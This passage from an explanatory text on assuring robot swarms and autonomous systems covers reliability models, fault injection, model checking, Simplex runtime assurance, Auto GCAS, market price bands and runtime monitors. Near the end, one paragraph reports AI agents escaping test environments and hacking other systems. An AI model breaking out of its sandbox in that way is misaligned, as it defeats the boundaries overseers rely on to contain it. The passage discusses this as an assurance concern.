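where *D* is another constant. A robot can stall anywhere in the disc, so on average the swarm has to travel half its diameter to get clear. The self-repair time is therefore

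*t*ₛ = *d*/(2*v*) = (*D*√*N*/2) ÷ (*C*/√*N*) = (*D*/2*C*) × *N*

The two square roots multiply to give *N*, so doubling the number of robots doubles the time. In the experiment, ten robots took 879 seconds to escape from one stalled robot, which gives a constant of 87.9 seconds for each robot in the swarm.

The model then calculates the swarm's reliability, which is the probability that at least 90% of the robots survive one self-repair time. A swarm of 40 robots needs about 59 minutes to repair itself. On average, 4.6 robots will fail in that time, and the swarm can tolerate four. Reliability is about 0.5 for 40 robots, about 0.9 for 20, and practically zero for 100.

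A larger swarm has more robots that can fail, and each repair takes longer, so the number of failures during a repair grows roughly with *N*². The number the swarm can tolerate grows only with *N*. With these constants, failures exceed what the swarm can tolerate at a little over 30 robots. More reliable robots raise this limit. Tripling the mean time to failure to 24 hours increases the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70.

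An earlier model by Winfield and Nembrini assumed that a single stalled robot always stops the swarm. In that model, if each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling and a 1 in 10 chance of breaking down completely, the most reliable swarm has three or four robots, too few for the behaviours they wanted. In the later experiments, ten robots always escaped from one stalled member, so the assumption was too strict.

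The figure of 40 robots doesn't deserve much weight either. Nobody had tested the 90% rule on more than ten robots, and the self-repair constant comes from a single swarm size. The model also assumes that the swarm stays circular as it grows and that every failure is of the worst kind, in which a robot's motors stop but it keeps signalling. Bjerknes and Winfield concede that the true reliability may be somewhat higher or lower. Their general point needs less support, since one swarm that gets worse as it grows is enough to refute the claim that swarms are robust and scalable by default.

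Other mechanisms scale differently. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), robots use a two-thirds majority vote to agree on what they have observed. A swarm of 12 can tolerate four faulty members and a swarm of 48 can tolerate 16. Both can tolerate a third, but if one robot in ten is faulty by accident, the small swarm has room for three more bad members and the large one has room for 11. These robots have to out-vote a faulty neighbour, and in a large group that is easier than physically leaving one behind.

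The extra room matters because some robots may be hostile, and a hostile robot can have the same effect as a faulty one. These effects can add up. If four of the 12 robots are already hostile, one honest robot's faulty observation can delay the agreement or push it towards the wrong answer. An assurer who counts only accidental breakdowns will therefore overestimate how many the swarm can tolerate.

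### Repairing, avoiding or recalling failed robots

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system, so that healthy robots can recognise a failed neighbour and limit the harm it does. Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016), in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, built one for the beacon swarm in simulation. They considered robots whose batteries are too low to drive the motors but can still power the signals. This fault is realistic. When they drained the batteries of four real e-pucks, the robots kept signalling for 26 to 30 minutes after their wheels had stopped.

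In the first design, the nearest healthy robot shared its energy with the stalled one, but this could drain the donor. In the second, three robots donated energy but got in one another's way. The third design imitated granulomas, clusters of immune cells that wall off an infection. The number of helpers depended on how much energy the stalled robot needed, and the rest of the swarm treated the whole cluster as an obstacle. Under the original rules, a simulated swarm of ten stopped short of the beacon when three robots stalled, but with the third design the swarm reached it even when five stalled. However, sharing energy doesn't help a robot with a broken motor, and the team had not yet tried the method on real robots.

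A cruder remedy is to switch a stalled robot off. This should work in the beacon swarm, because a silent robot is only an obstacle, but not in a swarm that relies on cameras, where a switched-off robot is as visible as a working one. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated such camera-based swarms with 25 to 60 robots, each trying to keep a fixed distance from the neighbours it could see. Stuck robots anchored the healthy ones. As the share of stuck robots rose, the swarm took longer to start moving in one direction, or never did, and the same percentage of failures seemed to affect larger swarms more.

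A moving camera makes everything appear to move, so a robot can't easily tell that a neighbour has stopped. Shefi and colleagues borrowed a solution from locusts, which march in short bursts. Each robot pauses now and then, watches its neighbours while it is still, and afterwards keeps away from any that did not move. But when two healthy robots paused at the same moment, each took the other for broken, and the swarm split into groups heading in different directions. The researchers fixed this by giving each robot a 50% chance, at each step, of treating a suspect neighbour as faulty. A swarm of 40 with eight stuck robots then moved in good order, though the pauses slowed it down.

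O'Keeffe (2025) argues in *Anticipating Degradation* for acting before a robot fails. Motors and sensors often wear out gradually, for example as dirt builds up, so a robot may have time to drive back to base for maintenance. O'Keeffe simulated swarms collecting items in a 10 m by 10 m arena, and compared sending worn robots back to base with switching them off where they stood.

Switching robots off solved one problem, but the dead robots became obstacles. They blocked the corridors in a version of the arena that had three, and they got in the way even on open ground. A robot that has to steer around a dead one spends longer beside it, so it is more likely to break down there too, making the obstacle larger. Failures occasionally helped, because robots that stalled outside the corridors reduced the traffic inside them.

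When both strategies used the same fault detector, recalling robots led to at least 64% more items being collected than switching them off in ten of 11 comparisons. Much of this gain came from the detector raising the alarm at a time that suited recall. Compared with switching robots off at the ideal time, recall did between 16% worse and 50% better in those ten cases. The exception was a swarm of five robots that had to relay their positions to one another. Five were already too few for that task, and recall did worse than either version of switching off. Recall usually worked best when robots turned back with their motors or sensors at 60% to 80% of full health. Leaving earlier wasted working time, and leaving later made it hard to get home.

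### Sweeping the conditions and injecting faults

Bjerknes and Winfield knew which fault to look for, but the assurer of an unfamiliar swarm has to search. The simplest method is a simulation sweep, which varies the conditions systematically and runs the system several times at each setting. Vega and colleagues used this method to find their six outcomes from one circling rule. *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* adds statistics to such simulations to estimate how likely an emergent behaviour is.

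The number of runs in a sweep grows quickly. Five conditions with ten values each make 100,000 settings, and ten runs at each setting make a million runs. A coarser sweep saves time but can miss a narrow band of bad behaviour. Seven robots broke up a circle that six could hold, so a sweep that jumped from five robots to ten would have missed the change. It makes sense to start with a coarse sweep and then add runs wherever neighbouring settings give different results.

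Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system reacts. The assurer doesn't have to wait hours for a motor to fail, but the method reveals only the effects of the faults someone thought to inject. In one foraging test in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, a failure only reduces the number of robots available for work. The paper presents its fault tests as representative examples and disclaims any worst-case guarantee. If Bjerknes and Winfield had tested no fault except the removal of robots, their swarm would have looked very robust, because two dead robots delayed it by only about two minutes.

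An analysis on paper, like Winfield and Nembrini's, is a low-effort way to decide which faults to inject. It should cover partial and intermittent faults as well as total and permanent ones. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) points out that swarm research has usually studied permanent faults. The beacon swarm can eventually leave a permanently stalled robot behind, but a robot that stalls, recovers and catches up could hold the swarm back repeatedly.

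### Checking every possible run of a model

Model checking covers every possible run of a simplified model of the system, whereas simulations and experiments only sample the system's possible runs. The assurer describes the robots and their surroundings as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this never happens" or "this eventually happens". A program then explores every reachable state. If the requirement can fail, the program produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

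Winfield, Sa and colleagues tried a related approach early on in *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*. They specified each robot, combined the specifications into one for the swarm, and tried to prove that it implied the group behaviour they wanted. Their robots moved on a grid, and one that lost contact with its neighbours turned back. An automatic prover could handle the problem, but translating it produced a very large number of logical clauses, and the proofs took a long time.

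The obstacle is the number of possible states, which multiplies with every robot. A robot on a grid of 25 squares that can face in four directions has 100 possible states. Two robots have 10,000 between them, and ten have 10²⁰. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, reports that this explosion hinders conventional model checking of swarms. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes one line of work that used models close to the robots' real controllers, where checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots. It also notes that such models leave out physical movement, which may cause the unforeseen behaviour.

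### Finding the size at which a behaviour appears

Checking three robots doesn't establish what 30 will do. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, therefore look for a population threshold. They define a property as emergent if there is some number *t* such that every swarm of *t* or more robots has it. Smaller swarms may or may not have it.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method replaces the infinitely many swarm sizes with one finite model. The model follows as many individual robots as the property mentions. For the others, it records only which states contain at least one robot. The method then lists the possible courses of events in this model, cutting off repeating cycles, and counts how many robots each one requires. The largest count gives a candidate for *t*. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that swarms of at least that size either all have the property or all lack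 it, so a single ordinary model check at size *t* settles the question for every larger swarm.

In their worked example, the robots move on a 5 by 5 grid whose edges wrap around, and the property is that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. The threshold swarm size is 16, and the check at 16 fails, so no swarm of 16 or more robots is certain to settle into one stable cluster. Simulation could not establish this, because the result covers swarms of unlimited size. However, the example set the threshold in the turning-back rule to zero, whereas Winfield and Nembrini normally used two or three, so it may show little about a properly tuned swarm.

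The method can also miss failures that appear only in large swarms, as they did in the beacon swarm. If 25 squares can hold any number of robots, the robots in the model must be able to share a square. Real robots can't, and crowding is one of the main reasons large swarms jam. The definition of emergence also excludes behaviour with an upper size limit. Kouvaros and Lomuscio mention that ten flying robots might hold a formation that breaks when another joins. An assurer often needs to know both the smallest and the largest swarm that will work. The beacon swarm needs at least five robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield estimate that with 40 it has no better than an even chance of working.

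Related methods search for other limits. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) checks whether a bad state is reachable for any number of agents, for example whether two of them can ever be in a restricted area together. The amber zone in the robot cloakroom has this kind of limit. In *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Kouvaros and Lomuscio inject faults into the model and look for the ratio of faulty to healthy robots below which a swarm still meets its specification. *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, computes the largest such ratio automatically. A computed ratio would be firmer than the 10% that Bjerknes and Winfield estimated from 20 runs with stalled robots, provided that the model includes whatever makes a stalled robot dangerous.

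### Using several methods on one swarm

Each method has a different weakness, so they are worth combining. Abeywickrama and colleagues did this in the cloakroom study, in which robots kept entering the fire-exit zone. Besides the five trials with real robots, they ran 1,000 in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one that modelled friction and collisions. They also used the simulation data to build a model for PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models. To limit the number of states, the model tracked how many robots were searching, carrying or avoiding something, rather than each robot separately. PRISM found a counterexample in which a robot reached the red zone at step 11.

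All the methods found that the swarm broke the requirement, but their estimates of how badly differed. The table gives the average time in each situation during a 200-second trial.

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The simulation was too optimistic on every measure, by a factor of four in one case. This did not change the verdict, because the requirement allowed no time in the red zone. If it had allowed 60 seconds, the swarm would have passed in simulation and failed in reality. The size of the gap is uncertain, because there were only five real trials and the tracking system lost the robots' positions 10% to 21% of the time.

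The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The PRISM model's probabilities came from the simulations, averaged over all the trials, so any errors in them carried over. The model can explore combinations of events that the simulations did not produce, but it can't reveal that the simulator has the friction wrong, so the real robots provided the only independent check.

### How much a clean test record is worth

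Suppose a swarm goes through *n* trials without a single failure. Its true failure rate might still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one for which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

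(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If *n* trials produce no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

A hundred trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 200 seconds each, the length of a cloakroom trial, these would take nearly seven days of continuous running. A claim of less than one in a million would need three million trials, or 19 years. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

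For very small samples, the exact equation is better than the shortcut. Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm escaped from a single stalled robot in all ten runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Abeywickrama and colleagues could run only five trials with real robots, and five trials without a failure would have been compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

Fault injection can yield more information from a small number of trials. With ten robots and a self-repair time of about 15 minutes, the *k*-out-of-*N* formula gives a chance of about 3.5% that two or more fail within one such period. When Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately stalled two robots, the swarm broke down in four runs out of ten. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough breakdown rate of 1.4% per period, so ten ordinary runs of that length would most likely have shown no breakdown. The estimate then depends on the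 robots' failure rate and on the assumption that stalled motors are the only fault that matters.

The 3/*n* rule also requires the trials to resemble real use. A thousand runs in an empty room, or a thousand that begin from nearly the same positions, are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate events with real crowds. Trials that target the hardest conditions are the best way to find failures, but they can't show how often failures will occur in ordinary use. A clean record applies only to the version tested. If the team changes the avoidance distance or adds an eleventh robot, it has to restart the count unless it can explain why the earlier trials still apply.

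## Setting a behavioural envelope and a fallback

A behavioural envelope is a boundary within which anything the system does is acceptable, and a fallback takes over before the system can cross it. An assurer can therefore vouch for a system, such as a swarm or a learning system, without predicting everything it will do inside the envelope.

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter between a machine and a controller that nobody has fully verified. The filter must keep the machine safe while changing the controller's commands no more than safety requires. Because the safety argument does not depend on how the controller works, a team can keep it after retraining or replacing a robot's controller, but still has to test whether the robot does its job.

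### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, in which a switch chooses between two controllers. The untrusted controller runs the system in normal operation. It may be a neural network, a set of swarm rules or a human pilot, and it needs no proof of safety. The trusted fallback does something much simpler, such as braking to a halt, so engineers can verify it thoroughly. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, traces runtime assurance to work by Lee and colleagues in 1999 and by Sha in 2001, who argued for using simplicity to control complex software.

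The switch depends on a set of states *S* from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state that the command would lead to a moment later.
3. If that state is in *S*, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it is not, the switch sends the fallback's command instead.

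Suppose the system starts in *S*. The monitor lets a command from the untrusted controller through only if it leads to another state in *S*, and the engineers chose *S* so that the fallback's commands also keep the system there. The system therefore stays in *S* at every step, whatever the untrusted controller proposes. The proof requires no assumptions about the untrusted controller, so it covers even behaviour that people can discover only by running the system.

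The proof relies on the model, the sensors, the switch and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues raise the worry that the checker itself needs checking, and supporters of Simplex answer that a simple switch and a preplanned fallback are much easier to verify than a neural network. The extra parts still cost money, can fail, and give attackers more targets. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller could do the whole job.

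The designers must also decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. If it returns as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers at the boundary, which wears out motors and jolts passengers. If the fallback stays active until some further condition holds, such as a person's approval, the rapid switching stops but the interruption lasts longer.

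### Switching while the fallback still works

A set of states is invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set and follows that controller never leaves it. *S* has to be invariant under the fallback, and every state in it has to meet the safety requirement. *S* is usually smaller than the set of all states that currently meet the requirement. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A switch triggered only when the requirement failed would hand control to the fallback too late for it to help.

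How much room a fallback needs is easy to work out for a robot driving straight at a wall. Let *v* be its speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes act, and *a* the rate at which they slow it down. The robot covers *vτ* during the delay and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so it needs a distance of

*s* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225 m to stop. If the switch happens 0.2 m from the wall, the robot hits the wall at about 0.22 m/s, and if it happens at 0.1 m, the robot hits at full speed, just as the brakes come on.

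*S* therefore consists of all combinations of distance *d* and speed *v* for which *d* is at least *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*), so a slower robot may go closer. The robot needs about 0.08 m at 0.25 m/s, the cloakroom's speed limit near visitors, and 0.7 m at 1 m/s. A monitor that checks ten times a second must also allow for the distance the robot covers between checks, up to 0.05 m at 0.5 m/s, unless it predicts one step ahead as the Simplex monitor does.

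The result depends on what is assumed about approaching traffic and the slope of the floor. Two robots heading for each other at 0.5 m/s need 0.45 m between them. A robot takes 0.7 s to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers nearly a metre, so it has to start reacting when the person is about 1.2 m away. If the brakes provide 1 m/s² on level ground, a downhill slope of three degrees cancels about half of that and raises the robot's stopping distance to roughly 0.36 m. On a downhill slope of six degrees, the robot cannot stop at all. The cloakroom's stated conditions allow slopes of up to 20 degrees, so a team that measured braking only on its flat laboratory floor would have the wrong envelope for some of the floors it had approved.

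For a robot and a wall, engineers can calculate the whole of *S* in advance. For a machine with many moving parts this is often impossible, and Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative that checks one state at a time. The monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state for a few seconds, and accepts the state if the simulated run breaks no limit and ends in a state that engineers already know is safe indefinitely. For a ground robot that could be standing still in a safe place, and for an aeroplane, which cannot stop in mid-air, it could be circling in clear airspace. Small safe sets like these are much easier to find than large ones, and the simulation extends them, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead it runs.

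Some systems are too random for any fallback to guarantee safety forever. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker definition of an invariant set, in which some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set for *N* steps with probability at least 1 − *ε*. The paper estimates such sets from data for learning agents.

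### Choosing a fallback that is safe for the group

Stopping or landing usually makes a single robot safe. In July 2023, Melbourne held a light show with 500 drones. TII reports that after a technical glitch, as many as 440 of them tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost in the water. Nobody was hurt, but the fallback, which would have worked over a field, destroyed most of the fleet because the drones were over a river.

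In a swarm, one robot's fallback can also harm the others. Stopping the wheels alone would be a poor fallback for Bjerknes and Winfield's beacon swarm, because a robot that kept flashing would hold the others back, just as one with failed motors did. The fallback would also have to switch off the flashing, and even then the stopped robot would block a narrow aisle.

A system can also stay safe but fail at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most work in this field protects the vehicle, for example from collisions, without checking whether it can still reach its checkpoints with its remaining resources. A cloakroom robot that brakes for every passer-by might run out of battery before it returns any jackets. Part of the envelope should therefore protect the system's ability to finish its task.

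Separate envelopes can conflict. Suppose an aircraft has one safeguard against hitting the ground and another against leaving its permitted airspace. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if both dangers arise together, a design that responds to the most urgent one may steer the aircraft clear of the ground and then across the airspace boundary. A combined design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes longer to develop and costs more. Similarly, a cloakroom robot that swerves around a visitor may end up in front of the fire exit.

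Limits on the group, such as the cloakroom's limit of one robot in the amber zone, need a different kind of envelope. The team could let the robots share their positions, but safety would then depend on the network. It could instead ban every robot from the zone, which guarantees the group limit without any messages but closes a route that one robot could have used safely.

The better engineers know their fallback, the more freedom they can give the untrusted controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that Simplex can be only as permissive as the region from which the fallback is certified to recover. If the robot's brakes can achieve 2 m/s² but the team has certified only 1 m/s², the switch takes over at 0.225 m when 0.163 m would have been enough. Jäger and colleagues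 switch between several fallbacks depending on the situation, which enlarges the region where the untrusted controller may act. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when the untrusted controller had learned by imitation.

A gradual handover also preserves more freedom than a switch. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) mix the pilot's command with the fallback's using a number *λ* between 0 and 1. Far from any limit, *λ* is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the aircraft nears the edge of its safe region, *λ* rises towards 1. They tested this on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and position. The aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen scenarios are few, but trying to break a limit reveals much more about it than the same number of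 ordinary flights would.

Swarm researchers already use this gentler kind of filter. The Robotarium is a laboratory where people anywhere can upload code and run it on a group of small wheeled robots. Its staff can't check every program in advance. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the laboratory treats the uploaded code as a black box and makes the smallest change to each command that will prevent a collision. Users still get whatever group behaviour their code produces, good or bad.

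### A corridor of correct behaviour

A robot can brake to avoid a wall, but no single action can restore a factory after one of its machines loses a tool. Organic computing, a field that builds systems able to organise and repair themselves, has its own kind of envelope for such cases. *Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour* (Nafz, Seebach and colleagues, 2011) describes one called the Restore Invariant Approach. The designers write a logical condition, INV, that separates good states of the whole system from bad ones. The states that satisfy INV form the "corridor of correct behaviour". Inside the corridor, the system organises itself without interference. When it leaves, it must reconfigure itself until INV holds again.

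"Invariant" has a weaker meaning here than in Simplex, where the system provably never leaves an invariant set under the fallback. INV is a condition that the system acts to maintain but sometimes breaks.

Nafz and colleagues use a production line as their example. INV requires, among other things, that each machine has only jobs it can still perform and that whenever a machine passes on a workpiece, the receiving machine is set to accept it. Suppose machines 2, 3 and 4 perform jobs N, M and O in that order, and machine 3 loses the ability to do M. It starts a small group, called a coalition, and sends its neighbours requests to join. Machine 2 can't do M but machine 4 can, so machine 4 takes over M and machine 3 takes over O. Workpieces now go from 2 to 4 to 3, and machine 5, which used to receive them from machine 4, has to accept them from machine 3. The rest of the factory keeps working,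 and no central controller is involved.

The search for a new arrangement can use an unreliable method, such as a genetic algorithm or a neural network, because a short, verified program called a result checker tests each proposed arrangement against INV and blocks any that fails. As in Simplex, a simple component determines whether an untrusted component's output is used. But the checker can only reject bad arrangements, so if the search never finds a good one, the factory stays outside the corridor.

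The formal requirement on reconfiguration allows for this:

□(¬INV → ◇(INV ∨ Θ))

The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "now or eventually", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Whenever INV fails, the system must eventually restore it or reach a state where Θ holds. The designers choose Θ to cover cases where INV can no longer be restored, for example because no working machine can do M. If Θ means only that the algorithm reported finding no solution, an algorithm that gives up every time meets the requirement. A useful guarantee needs a stricter Θ, such as one that holds only when the spare capacity has really run out.

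The formula has no deadline either, and it applies only after INV has failed. This is acceptable for a production line, where a broken condition means a pause in output, but it would be useless against collisions, because nothing can undo one. Simplex acts before the violation, so it suits irreversible harm, while the corridor suits harm that the system can repair. A cloakroom could use both, braking when a visitor steps in front of a robot and reconfiguring when an aisle has lost its robots.

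The corridor can be restored locally, which matters particularly for large swarms. Nafz and colleagues report that if a coalition restores INV among its own members, INV holds again for the whole system, provided nothing has failed outside the coalition. They can also prove properties of the working system without examining the search algorithm, assuming only that reconfiguration meets its requirement. These proofs cover systems with an unknown number of machines, but they apply to production lines and similar systems in which work passes from one machine to the next. A swarm of moving robots would need its own INV and its own proof.

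### Fighter aircraft and the ground

The US Air Force has used a Simplex-type envelope on its F-16s since late 2014. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot is the untrusted controller. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

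In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Hobbs and colleagues write that Auto GCAS took over at about the instructor's third call and pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

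The system must first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. It therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a component it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues call this order of priorities critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

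The engineers still had to decide when the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers decided that the system should act no earlier than 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground. An attentive pilot would already have acted by then, so the automatic recovery should not annoy them. The system can act this late because its fallback is a single manoeuvre with well-understood physics.

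Auto GCAS has a good record. Testers carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 project, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, and later changes widened the protection and reduced unwanted activations. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which is the accident the system is meant to prevent. However, a count of saves does not measure how often the system intervened without need. Real emergencies are rare, so false alarms could outnumber them even at a low rate.

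Auto GCAS's designers accepted that it can't prevent every crash. Every condition that keeps it inactive leaves some aircraft unprotected for a while. In return, pilots fly as they like almost all the time and leave the system on. Whoever assures a swarm faces the same trade-off, because the operator will widen or disable a boundary that constantly interrupts the robots.

### Stock markets and price bands

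Stock markets are more like swarms than fighter aircraft are, because prices emerge from many traders reacting to one another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. Regulators responded with limits on individual shares, which they later refined into price bands. For large companies, the band is normally 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. Shares cannot trade outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, the exchange halts trading in the share for five minutes. The band is the behavioural envelope, within which traders can trade freely, and the halt is the fallback.

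On 24 August 2015 the fallback, a halt in trading, contributed to the problem. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and arbitrage normally keeps its price close to the value of the basket. If the fund becomes too cheap, traders buy it and sell the shares inside it, which brings the two prices back together. With many funds halted, and some shares halted or not yet open, traders could not make both trades or be sure what a fund was worth. Many stayed away, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

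Each halt followed a sensible rule for one security, but together the halts hampered the mechanism that corrects prices across the market. The robots that pass every test alone and fail as a group show the same pattern. More generally, if a group normally corrects its errors through interaction, a fallback that stops the interaction also stops the correction.

China's experience was worse. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the main index of large Chinese companies halted the whole market for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed it for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days. The scheme may have hastened the selling it was supposed to calm, because traders who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the index reached the limit.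 Only two percentage points separated the first halt from closure, so they also had little time to wait. The size of this effect is uncertain, because prices were falling anyway and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the limits.

Traders can see a price limit coming and change their behaviour because of it, whereas the ground doesn't move in response to an approaching F-16. The Simplex proof still holds when a boundary changes behaviour in this way, and a closed market has no trades outside the band. But the proof can't establish that behaviour inside the boundary remains as good as before. An assurer has to test that with the envelope in place, including what happens when many parts reach their limits together.

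### Narrowing the operating conditions

Sometimes no fallback is good enough for certain places, and the operator has to keep the system out of them. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that year. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, a Fortune report from the same month, adds that the cars kept running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week.

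The restriction left the driving software unchanged but stopped it from operating in one setting where it had behaved badly. Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, and the company says the freeway incidents injured nobody. These figures support keeping the cars on city streets, but they provide little evidence about construction closures on freeways, which make up a tiny share of those miles.

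A fallback that stops the car also needs more distance on a freeway. With the same 0.2 s delay and braking of 5 m/s², a car needs 12 m to stop from 10 m/s but 96 m from 30 m/s. The stopped car may then be in the path of fast traffic. This was not why California acted, but it means an envelope worked out for city streets can't simply be reused on freeways.

An operator can enforce a ban on all freeway driving from a map, though the ban looks like a crude way to avoid a few closures. A narrower rule would allow freeway driving except where there is a closure, but the cars would then have to recognise closures reliably, and that is what had gone wrong. Similarly, the operator of a swarm can easily refuse to release an eleventh robot, while a rule against operating "when the room is too crowded" depends on somebody measuring the crowd.

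A boundary also has to hold in practice. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A test environment is an envelope in which people let an agent act freely because they believe its actions can't reach anything outside, and in these cases they were wrong. An assurer who relies on such a boundary needs evidence that something outside the agent enforces it and that the agent can't switch that safeguard off.

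## Monitoring a running system

The monitor in the Simplex architecture checks one predicted state at a time, but many requirements concern a stretch of time. For example, Abeywickrama and colleagues require every cloakroom robot outside the delivery site to move at least every 100 seconds. A snapshot of a motionless robot can't show whether it meets this requirement, so a runtime monitor has to store earlier observations.

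### From a written rule to a verdict

In temporal logic, the rule for one robot is

□(*outside* → ◇≤100 *moves*)

where → means "implies" and ◇≤100 means "now or within the next 100 seconds". The monitor needs only a counter. It resets the counter to zero whenever the robot moves or is in the delivery site, and otherwise adds one every second. If the counter passes 100, the robot has broken the rule.

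| Time | What the robot does | Counter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Leaves the delivery site and stops in an aisle | 0 | Undecided |
| 95 s | Still in the aisle | 95 | Undecided |
| 96 s | Drives on | 0 | Undecided |
| 130 s | Parks in the delivery site | 0 | Undecided |
| 410 s | Leaves and stops beside a shelf | 0 | Undecided |
| 510 s | Still beside the shelf | 100 | Undecided |
| 511 s | Still beside the shelf | 101 | Violated |
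| 520 s | Drives on | 0 | Violated |

The verdict at 520 seconds is still "violated" because moving again can't undo the gap. "Satisfied" never appears, because a robot that has behaved well so far may still stall later. If the rule applied only until closing time, the monitor could report "satisfied" when the cloakroom closed. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) notes more generally that a monitor observes only the finite beginning of a behaviour that may go on forever. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to give one of them at 95 seconds without enough evidence, because the robot could still keep the rule or break it.

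Other rules can produce any of the three verdicts during a run. Suppose a robot must hold a jacket until delivering it. The verdict is undecided while the robot holds the jacket, satisfied once the robot delivers it, and violated if the robot drops it on the way.

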